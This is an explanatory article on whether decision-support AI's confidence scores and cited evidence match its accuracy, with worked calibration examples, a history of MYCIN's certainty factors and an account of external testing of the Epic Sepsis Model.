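# Confidence scores and cited evidence in decision-support AI, and whether stated certainty matches accuracy

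## What a confidence report claims and how it is checked

Decision-support AI is software that recommends something to a person who then decides. It may suggest a diagnosis to a doctor, flag a patient for a nurse's attention or point a lawyer to a precedent. In the 1970s researchers wrote such programs as collections of hand-made rules. By 2026 many run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce an answer word by word. Besides a recommendation, the software may give a measure of certainty, list its evidence and explain why it rejected the alternatives. The reader rarely has time to redo the analysis, so this added information can determine whether she follows the advice.

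A confidence score and the evidence cited for a recommendation are separate claims, and either can be false even when the recommendation is right. Testing them requires records of many past answers, and sometimes running the software again on altered inputs. Developers of the best-known language models seldom publish such tests. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

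### One recommendation, three claims

In an invented case, a patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and chest pain, ten days after a knee replacement. The hospital's software recommends giving a blood thinner immediately, before the scan, and estimates an 80% probability of a clot in the lung. It lists as evidence the operation, a heart rate of 118 and a guideline passage that advises early treatment when suspicion is high. It rejects pneumonia because the patient has no fever and a clear chest X-ray.

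If diagnostic software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a clot, the figure means that about 80 in 100 patients given that score have one. A single patient's scan reveals little about whether the figure is accurate, because even if it is, about one in five of these patients will have no clot. The hospital can check the figure by going through its records for all the patients who received it. If only 55 in 100 had a clot, the 80% figure is wrong.

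The cited evidence can fail in two ways, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set out to separate. Citation correctness means that the cited source supports the claim. The guideline citation lacks it if the passage turns out to concern some other group of patients. Citation faithfulness means that the model used the cited source to produce the claim. In the formal definition by Wallat and colleagues, a faithful citation points to a document that the system retrieved, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. Their example is the question of Germany's capital. A model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then look for a document that agrees and cite that one. The citation is correct and the reader sees nothing amiss, but the document played no part in the answer. (Usage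 varies: *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" for plain support by the source.)

An unfaithful citation matters to the doctor even when the guideline does support the treatment, because she checks the source in order to check the recommendation. She can't see the real grounds for the recommendation, and they may be bad ones that happened to give a good answer this time.

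The remark about pneumonia is a contrastive explanation, which means it explains why the software recommended one option rather than a named alternative. The remark is false if the patient has a fever. It is also false, though this is harder to see, if the temperature and the X-ray made no difference to the ranking. A tester can check this by entering the same patient with a temperature of 39.5 °C and a shadow on the lung. If pneumonia's position on the list doesn't change, the stated reason did not produce the ranking.

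### Calibration and discrimination on twenty answers

The certainty figure has the longest history of measurement, and its measures assess either calibration or discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given at 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. A system that gives 20% to all its right answers and 10% to all its wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

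Suppose a system answers twenty questions. It states 90% confidence in ten of its answers, and seven of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other ten, and six are right. Its average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 65%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. People also tend to be overconfident when judging their own answers, most of all on hard questions.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against stated confidence, with one point for each group of answers. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 60% group lies on the diagonal, and the 90% group lies 20 points below it, which indicates overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each group weighted by its share of the answers. Each group here contains half the answers, so the gaps of 0.20 and zero give an ECE of 0.10.

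The Brier score measures accuracy without grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 90%, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the twenty answers is 4.90, so the Brier score is 0.245.

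AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is chance. Thirteen right answers and seven wrong ones make 91 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 28 pairs and the lower score in 18. The other 45 are ties, which by convention count as half. The AUROC is therefore 50.5 out of 91, or about 0.555, which is barely above chance.

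If the same system instead reports 65% confidence every time, its ECE falls to zero, because 65% of its answers are right, and its Brier score improves to 0.2275. Both measures rate this as the better confidence report, but it is useless for deciding which answers to double-check, and its AUROC is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that reporting the same confidence every time drives ECE towards zero, and point out that the Brier score can't be gamed this way. That is true in general, but in this example the Brier score improves too. A system that knows only its overall accuracy scores 0.2275. The original system's exaggerated 90% reports added 0.02 to that, and its weak ability to tell right answers from wrong ones subtracted only 0.0025, so removing both lowers the score, which is an improvement.

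The best repair corrects the numbers and keeps the ranking. If the system said 70% where it used to say 90%, its ECE would be zero, its Brier score 0.225 and its AUROC still 0.555. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration, because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. But AUROC is arguably more important, because anyone with past records can correct inflated scores, at least while new cases resemble the old ones. If a system gives every answer 65%, relabelling the scores can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

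A reader needs the accuracy, a measure of calibration and a measure of discrimination, because quite different systems can have the same Brier score or ECE. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which introduced the Brier score, made a similar point. It includes a table of 85 rain forecasts that amounts to a reliability diagram. Rain fell in 7% of the cases where the forecasters had given it less than a 20% chance, and in only half of those where they had given it 80% or more. Brier added that even a good match between forecast and frequency would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that also depends on how often they approached 0 or 100%.

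### Why the Brier score rewards honest reporting

Some forecasters wrote down something other than what they believed because it would score better. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, called this "playing the system" and wanted a score that gave them no reason to do it.

If a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right but reports q, her expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report affects only the first term, which reaches its minimum of zero when q equals p. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 when she reports 70%, 0.25 when she reports 90% and 0.30 when she reports 100%.

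Not every reasonable-looking score has this property. If the rule averaged the plain distance between report and outcome, without squaring, the honest 70% would cost 0.42 on average and a false 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best to feign certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory. They call a score strictly proper when the forecaster's true belief is the one report that gives her the best expected result. The Brier score qualifies. (Brier's own version also counted the squared error on the opposite outcome, so his figures run from 0 to 2, twice today's.)

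The guarantee covers only honesty about the forecaster's beliefs. An honest but badly informed forecaster still scores badly. A language model has this incentive only if someone trains it on such a score.

### How far to trust an ECE

One weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If eight of the ten answers at 60% in the example were right, confidence and accuracy would differ by 20 points in each of the two groups, and the ECE would be 0.20. With all twenty answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%, and the ECE would be zero because the overconfident and underconfident halves would cancel out. In practice, analysts usually divide the confidence scale into bands of equal width, often fifteen, and readers have to trust that choice.

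Small samples also inflate ECE. The measure adds up the sizes of gaps and ignores their direction, so chance deviations in different groups can't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated system that gives ten answers at 60% will get exactly six right only about one time in four. In the original example, a perfectly calibrated system tested on ten answers at 90% and ten at 60% would have an average ECE of about 0.095. The 0.10 computed above is close to that average, so these twenty answers don't show that the system is overconfident.

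Real tests often have too few questions to measure calibration error reliably. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated classifiers with known calibration error and compared it with the measured error. The distortion was worst for perfectly calibrated models. With fewer than 500 answers, only a miscalibration above 10% was reliably detectable, and detecting one of 2% took more than 10,000. Sorting answers by confidence into groups of equal size gave less biased estimates than using confidence bands of equal width. Sample size matters less for a badly calibrated model, because chance adds little to an error that is already large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated subsets from a 771-item test of gender bias and found that one DeepSeek model had a mean expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500.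 Claims of near-perfect calibration based on a few hundred questions deserve more suspicion.

One model can have a lower ECE than another just because it answers more questions correctly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that always state 90% confidence. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30. In the paper's experiments, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE in the opposite direction (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons), and rankings often reversed when accuracy was held equal. A user who wants to know whether to believe the 90% is right to prefer the first model, but its lower ECE doesn't show that it is better at recognising its own mistakes.

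### When to answer and when to abstain

A probability is useful when it changes what someone does. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstention (declining to answer, or passing the case to a person) scores 0. With probability p of being right, answering has an expected value of p − k(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3, and 90% when k is 9.

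In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose writing this rule into the instructions of standard tests. For a threshold t, they set the penalty k at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule solved for the penalty. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed scored both wrong answers and "I don't know" as zero. On those benchmarks, k and the threshold are both 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

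The rule also shows how useful the earlier measures are in practice. The table applies the rule to the three ways of reporting on the same twenty answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Points if an error costs 2 | Points if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten, 60% on ten | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 | +1 | −2 |
| 65% on all twenty | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% on ten, 60% on ten | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 | +1 | 0 |

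When the penalty for an error is 2, the confidence threshold for answering is 67%. The overconfident system answers its better ten questions and gains overall, while the system that always reports 65% answers none. The overconfident system is therefore more useful here, despite its worse ECE and Brier score. When the penalty is 3, the threshold rises to 75%. The overconfident system still answers those ten questions because it reports 90% confidence, but its real accuracy on them is 70%, so it loses overall. Overconfidence does harm when the threshold falls between real accuracy and reported confidence, and the threshold depends on the use.

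The calculation is harder in the emergency department. Withholding the blood thinner should not score zero if the patient has a clot, and a wrong treatment does more harm to someone prone to bleeding. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties would ideally reflect real harms, which vary with the application and the people using it. The software can supply p, but the doctor and the patient have to supply something like k.

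### Three ways to get a number from a language model

An older statistical classifier produces a probability as part of its normal working. With a language model there are several candidates for the number.

Stated confidence is the probability or certainty rating a model writes when asked, as in "I am 80% sure". It works with any model and any question, and it is the form of confidence users see. But the model generates the figure as it generates any other text, and it can change with the wording of the request.

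Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words and word fragments) in its answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, so long answers look doubtful just because they are long, and analysts often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.9. Both numbers describe a particular wording, so two ways of phrasing the same fact divide the probability between them. A variant called P(True) avoids part of this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and using the probability of "True" as the score. All these methods require access to the model's internal probabilities.

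Agreement confidence is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives the same answer. If it gives the same diagnosis in seven of ten samples, its agreement confidence is 70%. This method requires running the model several times but doesn't need access to its internals. A mistake that the model makes every time receives a score of 100%.

These are different quantities, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that disagreed about which works best, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Agreement had the highest correlation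 with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to skip. With so few questions, these differences could all be due to chance, and none of the three was reliable enough to determine on its own when the model should abstain. Anyone claiming that a language model "is calibrated" therefore has to specify which number the testers used and how they obtained it.

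### How probable, and on what evidence

Even a perfectly calibrated 80% doesn't indicate how good the evidence behind it is. In its estimates, the US National Intelligence Council states how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that judgement. High confidence generally indicates good information, or a question that allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence indicates credible and plausible information that isn't good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence indicates fragmentary or questionable information, or serious doubts about the sources. Before analysts separated likelihood from confidence, they often expressed doubts about their evidence by lowering the probability, which risked misrepresenting what they were estimating.

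Two estimates can give the same probability on very different amounts of evidence, and a calibration test does not measure that difference. A well-tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two chess players would also give a 50% chance that the better one has the white pieces. Both estimates would pass a calibration test, but another thousand tosses will barely change the first, while a glance at the board may move the second to nearly 0 or 100%.

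Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the question itself and can't be removed by further learning, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstaining when uncertainty is aleatoric, and retrieval or more training when it is epistemic. Suppose the software in the emergency department gives one patient 80% after reading a full history, blood results and an X-ray, and gives another 80% from two lines typed at reception. The probabilities are the same, but for the second patient the obvious next step is to ask more questions.

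## MYCIN's certainty factors and its answers to "why not"

MYCIN was a program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. The physician described a patient by answering the program's questions. MYCIN then listed the organisms that might be causing the infection, with a number showing how certain it was of each, and recommended drugs. The physician could also ask why it needed a piece of information, how it had reached a conclusion and why it had ruled out a particular organism. MYCIN was an early example of a system that both reported its certainty and explained its advice.

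Specialists in infectious disease supplied MYCIN's medical knowledge as if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and eventually 500. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is round and gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard laboratory stain), then it is Neisseria, with a certainty factor of 0.8. Certainty factors run from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true), and 0 means either no information or evidence that cancels out.

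MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions. It could establish some conditions by applying further rules, and others only by asking the physician.

### WHY and HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes excerpts from consultations about a bacterium in a patient's blood, which the program labels ORGANISM-1. The physician has answered fourteen questions. The fifteenth is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and she types WHY instead of answering.

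MYCIN displays Rule 037 and the conditions it has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. When she types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and shows that it needs the family because Rule 003 uses it to identify the organism.

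The physician can use HOW to ask what a conclusion is based on. When she asks why MYCIN concluded that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027, which gave that conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8 and gave 0.2 to the possibility that the organism grows only without oxygen. When she asks about the finding that the organism is gram-negative, it displays "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

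Users can attach certainties to their answers, and in answering question 9 the physician gave *E. coli* 0.3. After the consultation she can ask MYCIN for its evidence that the organism is *E. coli*, and it lists three rules with the running total after each: 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

If one finding supports a hypothesis at x and another supports it at y, MYCIN combines them into a factor of x + y(1 − x). The second finding closes a fraction y of the gap between x and 1. Findings of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.76, and the order doesn't matter. In the *E. coli* case, the last rule raised the total from 0.55 to 0.74. That increase of 0.19 closed about 0.42 of the remaining 0.45 gap, so the rule contributed about 0.42. A rule can contribute less than its full strength (0.9 for Rule 003) because MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition.

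MYCIN at first kept separate totals of the evidence for and against a hypothesis, then subtracted the second from the first. This gave opposing evidence too much weight. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a hypothesis to 0.999, and a single opposing rule at 0.8 would cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 cut-off below which MYCIN treated a conclusion as unknown. Around 1977 Bill van Melle, a member of the project, changed the formula to divide the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives 0.995 in the same case.

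### Why not streptococcus

The physician can also ask, "Why did you rule out streptococcus as a possibility for ORGANISM-1?" MYCIN answers that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and offers to explain why that rule failed. The second condition of Rule 033 is that the organism is round. MYCIN had already established that this was false, so it never tried the rule. If she asks why it didn't conclude that the organism is round, it replies that the organism is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

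These answers come from the history tree, a record that MYCIN builds during the consultation. Each entry holds a goal, the questions and rules MYCIN used to pursue it, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. To answer a "why not" question, the program finds every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion and looks up what happened to it. In another excerpt, it reports that it skipped Rule 112 because of circular reasoning and prints the chain, in which identifying the organism required knowing its family, and finding the family required knowing the organism's identity. If the physician asks why MYCIN didn't conclude that the organism is *E. coli* when it did, the program ignores the mistaken premise and explains how it reached that conclusion.

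MYCIN gave *Bacteroides* a certainty factor of 0.7, almost as high as that of *E. coli*. A physician might well want to know why *E. coli* ranked higher, but none of the five types of question that the program could answer about a consultation compares two candidates. She would have to ask about each organism and compare the lists of rules herself. The "why not" answers are therefore limited contrastive explanations, which work well for an alternative that no rule supported but less well for a close runner-up.

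### What the number means

For the same organism, MYCIN gave *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.74, *Bacteroides* 0.7, *Klebsiella* 0.4 and five others between 0.02 and 0.22. The eight factors add up to 2.51. An organism has only one identity, so probabilities for the eight could not total more than 1.

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who devised certainty factors, defined them in 1975 as measures of how far evidence changes a belief. Write P(h) for the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) for its probability afterwards. If the evidence raises the probability, the measure of belief is

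MB = [P(h|e) − P(h)] / [1 − P(h)],

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the evidence lowers the probability, the measure of disbelief is

MD = [P(h) − P(h|e)] / P(h).

The certainty factor is MB − MD, and for a single piece of evidence one of the two is always zero.

A hypothesis can therefore have a higher factor than a more probable one. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, gives an example in which evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9. This removes half of the remaining doubt, so the factor is 0.5. The same evidence raises another hypothesis from 0.2 to 0.8, which removes three quarters of the doubt, so its factor is 0.75. The second hypothesis ranks higher although it is less probable. (A patient must be able to have both conditions at once, since the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 add up to more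 than 1.) Adams points out that the problem would disappear if all hypotheses started out equally probable.

The numbers in MYCIN's rules also had a looser meaning than their definition suggests. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the project's 1984 book, says that some factors came from published studies of how often a disease occurs, but that most mixed probability with costs and benefits. For example, *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule for burned patients gave it extra weight to make sure the treatment would cover it. A low factor could also mean that the rule's author doubted the rule. When the physician Victor Yu wrote the meningitis rules, he adjusted various factors to find a scale that worked with the formula and the 0.2 cut-off, according to a colleague's email of February 1976. The figure of 0.74 was not calculated from counts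 of patients.

### Why the designers avoided probabilities

The designers had first tried Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The theorem requires the base rate of each disease and the frequency of each finding among people who have it. Adams, who favoured probability theory, agreed that adequate data were lacking. Other medical programs made up for the missing data by assuming that findings were independent within each disease, which was often false.

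The experts' way of talking was another obstacle. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on the 1975 paper, describes what Shortliffe and Buchanan called the "paradox of belief". An expert may say that certain findings support a conclusion at 0.7, but deny that they support the opposite at 0.3. If these numbers were probabilities, they would have to add up to 1. Separate measures of belief and disbelief avoid the problem. According to *Certainty Factor Meaning*, Shortliffe also argued that a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't suit the way physicians rule diseases out.

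Certainty factors were also convenient, because they required one estimate per rule, where a sounder method would have required two or more. In January 1976 Shortliffe wrote an internal memo that set out five alternative models and argued for carefully considering one that used base rates. The team never built that model, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN was already giving good advice.

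### Hidden assumptions about independence

Adams showed that much of the model was ordinary probability theory. The formula for two supporting findings follows from the 1975 definition if the findings are independent, both among all patients and among those without the disease. He objected that under such assumptions an expert can't choose the factors freely. For example, if a disease affects 1 patient in 11, a first finding with a factor of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, its factor can be no higher than about 0.04, because anything larger would push the probability above 1. Experts who wrote rules one at a time could not have kept to such a limit.

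Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, found that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. He kept MYCIN's formula for combining factors but redefined them using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a finding is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In one version of the new definition, a supporting finding with likelihood ratio λ has a factor of 1 − 1/λ. Factors of 0.4 and 0.6 then correspond to ratios of about 1.67 and 2.5. Bayes' theorem multiplies these to give 4.17, which converts back to 0.76, the same result MYCIN's formula gives.

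The two definitions can give very different probabilities for the same certainty factor. Suppose an organism initially had a 1% chance of being the cause and its combined factor is 0.76. Under the 1975 definition, the evidence has removed 76% of the doubt, raising the probability to about 76%. Under the likelihood-ratio definition, the probability is about 4%. With an initial chance of 50%, the figures are 88% and 81%. A physician who reads 0.76 as "about three chances in four" may be roughly right about a common organism but badly wrong about a rare one.

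In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman explains that the redefinition still requires the findings to be independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second condition is harder to meet. He gives the example of identifying an aircraft by its speed, size and heat trail. These clues might well be independent within each type of aircraft, but "not this type" covers every other type at once, and in such a mixture speed and size will usually be correlated. The assumption is therefore stronger than the one in the simple Bayesian programs that certainty factors were meant to improve on.

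Where findings overlap, the formula counts the same evidence more than once. In another of Heckerman's examples, radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands have died at Chernobyl, all based on the same telephone interview. If each report had a factor of 0.6, the formula would give 0.94 for the three, although together they contain no more information than one report. Even weak findings can add up to near-certainty, since ten findings with a factor of 0.3 each give 0.97.

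Members of the project had already noticed the problem. In March 1976 William Clancey, then a student, sent his colleagues a memo about whether to carry an umbrella. One of his rules gave −0.9 for rain if it was summer, and two others gave 0.1 each for a cloudy sky and a forecast of a 20% chance. Together they came to −0.71, which meant not carrying an umbrella. But clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer than in winter, and Clancey himself rated the combination +0.5. He solved this by writing one rule for the whole combination, but that approach multiplies the number of rules.

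Heckerman recommends belief networks instead. These record which facts directly affect others and attach probabilities to those links. People building a network can state where evidence overlaps, and physicians can estimate how often a disease causes a symptom, which comes more naturally than estimating how often the symptom indicates the disease. Shortliffe came to a similar view. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman describe the limits of certainty factors and call belief networks a promising replacement.

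### What the tests of MYCIN measured

MYCIN's advice nevertheless did well in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the hospital had given. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

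The specialists found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, and the best scored 62.5%. The resident scored 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, as did three faculty members and the hospital's treatment. MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings, on only ten patients, so the study supports the claim that it was as good as the faculty members but not that it was better.

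The blinding and the human comparison made this result much easier to interpret than earlier ones. *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes two previous studies of blood infections in which the judges knew they were rating a computer. They approved of about 75% of its advice in both, but the team couldn't tell whether that was good because the same judges hadn't rated any physicians' advice.

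None of the three studies compared certainty factors with outcomes. Yu and colleagues rated choices of drug and mentioned MYCIN's likelihood estimates and justifications only in a list of other capabilities that might help a physician. A certainty factor isn't a probability, so the researchers would have had to convert it to one before testing its calibration. But they could have tested its discrimination by checking whether organisms with higher factors were more often the cause, because the laboratory eventually identified the organisms in these cases. Ten patients would have been far too few, though the team had also run several hundred other cases through the program.

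Good treatment choices are also weak evidence that the factors were accurate, as Clancey and Greg Cooper showed in a 1979 test. MYCIN stored factors as whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Clancey and Cooper reran the same ten meningitis cases after rounding every factor in the rules to the nearest value on a coarser scale. A scale with five intervals allowed only 0, 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and one with two intervals allowed only 0, 500 and 1,000. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the results.

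| Intervals on the scale | Cases with the same organisms and treatment | Cases with different organisms but the same treatment | Cases with different organisms and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Even with two intervals, the treatment stayed the same in seven cases, although the list of organisms changed in nine. One drug often covers many organisms, so the list could change without affecting the prescription. Chains of rules were short and only one rule applied to most conclusions, so the combining formula had little effect. MYCIN also chose which organisms to treat by cutting the list at the largest gap between certainty factors, so the spacing of the factors mattered more than their absolute values.

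This was reassuring about the prescriptions, and Adams had already suggested that short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses protected MYCIN from the flaws in its arithmetic. But if very different factors lead to the same treatment, a good treatment can't show that the factors were right. The designers accepted that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest factor was correct.

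### Faithful explanations without medical reasons

MYCIN's explanations had a stronger basis than its certainty factors. When MYCIN reported using Rule 037, it had used that rule, because the answer came from the record of the run and the displayed rule was a translation of the one in the program. The stated reason was therefore part of what produced the conclusion, which can't be assumed of explanations written by language models. However, MYCIN could read its rules but not the code that applied them, so the programmers wrote their knowledge of that code into the explanation routines by hand, and the accuracy of that part depended on their care.

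However, MYCIN's explanations went no further than its rules. Clancey discovered how much was missing when he tried to use those rules to teach medical students, in a program called GUIDON. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this, so it could cite the rule but not justify it. It also could not explain why taking steroids suggests *E. coli* as a cause of meningitis. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

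Even a faithful display could mislead. Some rules about alcoholism first required the patient to be over 17. MYCIN's developers assumed that children aren't alcoholics and added the condition to avoid a pointless question, but on the screen it looked like more medical evidence. The order of the questions could also mislead. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which reflected only when each rule had been entered, but a physician might suppose that it considered the most likely disease first.

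The reasons were hard to add. Clancey found that physicians who believed and followed a rule often couldn't explain why it was correct, or did so slowly and tentatively. He wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. For the rule that links alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program's explanation is that alcoholics can inhale secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weaker. This explains the medical basis for the rule, but MYCIN did not use this knowledge to reach its conclusion.

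The medical reason for a rule can matter more to a physician than the rule itself. If she knows that tetracycline stains children's teeth, she can weigh that against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat. With only the program's rule against giving children the drug, she has to follow it or ignore it.

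## The Epic Sepsis Model's risk scores under outside testing

The numbers in the Epic Sepsis Model come from the records of past patients, rather than from specialists' judgement as in MYCIN's rules, and hospitals can check them against what happens to new patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of a large share of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it about every 15 minutes.

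### How a record becomes an alert

The first version was a logistic regression whose weights Epic fitted to records from three health systems. The inputs included age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and procedures. To score a patient, the software multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to a fixed starting value. The total is the log-odds of sepsis, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of sepsis.

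In an invented example, the starting value is −4.0, which corresponds to a risk of 1.8%. High blood lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen) adds 1.2, a fast heartbeat adds 0.8 and the patient's age adds 0.5. The total is −1.5, so the odds are e^(−1.5), or about 0.22. The probability is therefore 0.22/1.22, or 18%, which gives the patient a score of 18.

In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model, explained its original score as the percent chance that a patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours. Read that way, the score can be tested directly for calibration.

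A hospital turns scores into alerts by choosing a threshold. A lower threshold catches more cases but sets off more false alarms. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, used a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested. If the score is the true percentage chance of sepsis, then by the break-even rule for answering or abstaining, a threshold of 6 suits a hospital that would accept about 16 false alarms to catch one case.

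### The Michigan test of 2021

External validation means testing a model on patients from a site not involved in building it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the original model this way in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used records from 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

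The model's AUROC was 0.63 in outside testing, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and in data it had reported with other health systems. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each true one. Alerts might have made a difference for only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, who were flagged and whose antibiotics were delayed. Calibration plots (reliability diagrams) showed that the scores were poor as probabilities too.

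In Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis left out the tuning that should come before deployment. It also said the threshold was low, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for doctors and nurses on the ward.

The complaint about the threshold is weak because AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so choosing a different one wouldn't change it. A higher threshold would also have missed even more than 67% of sepsis cases. The objection about tuning is stronger if tuning means refitting the model's weights to local patients, because that can change how the model ranks patients by risk.

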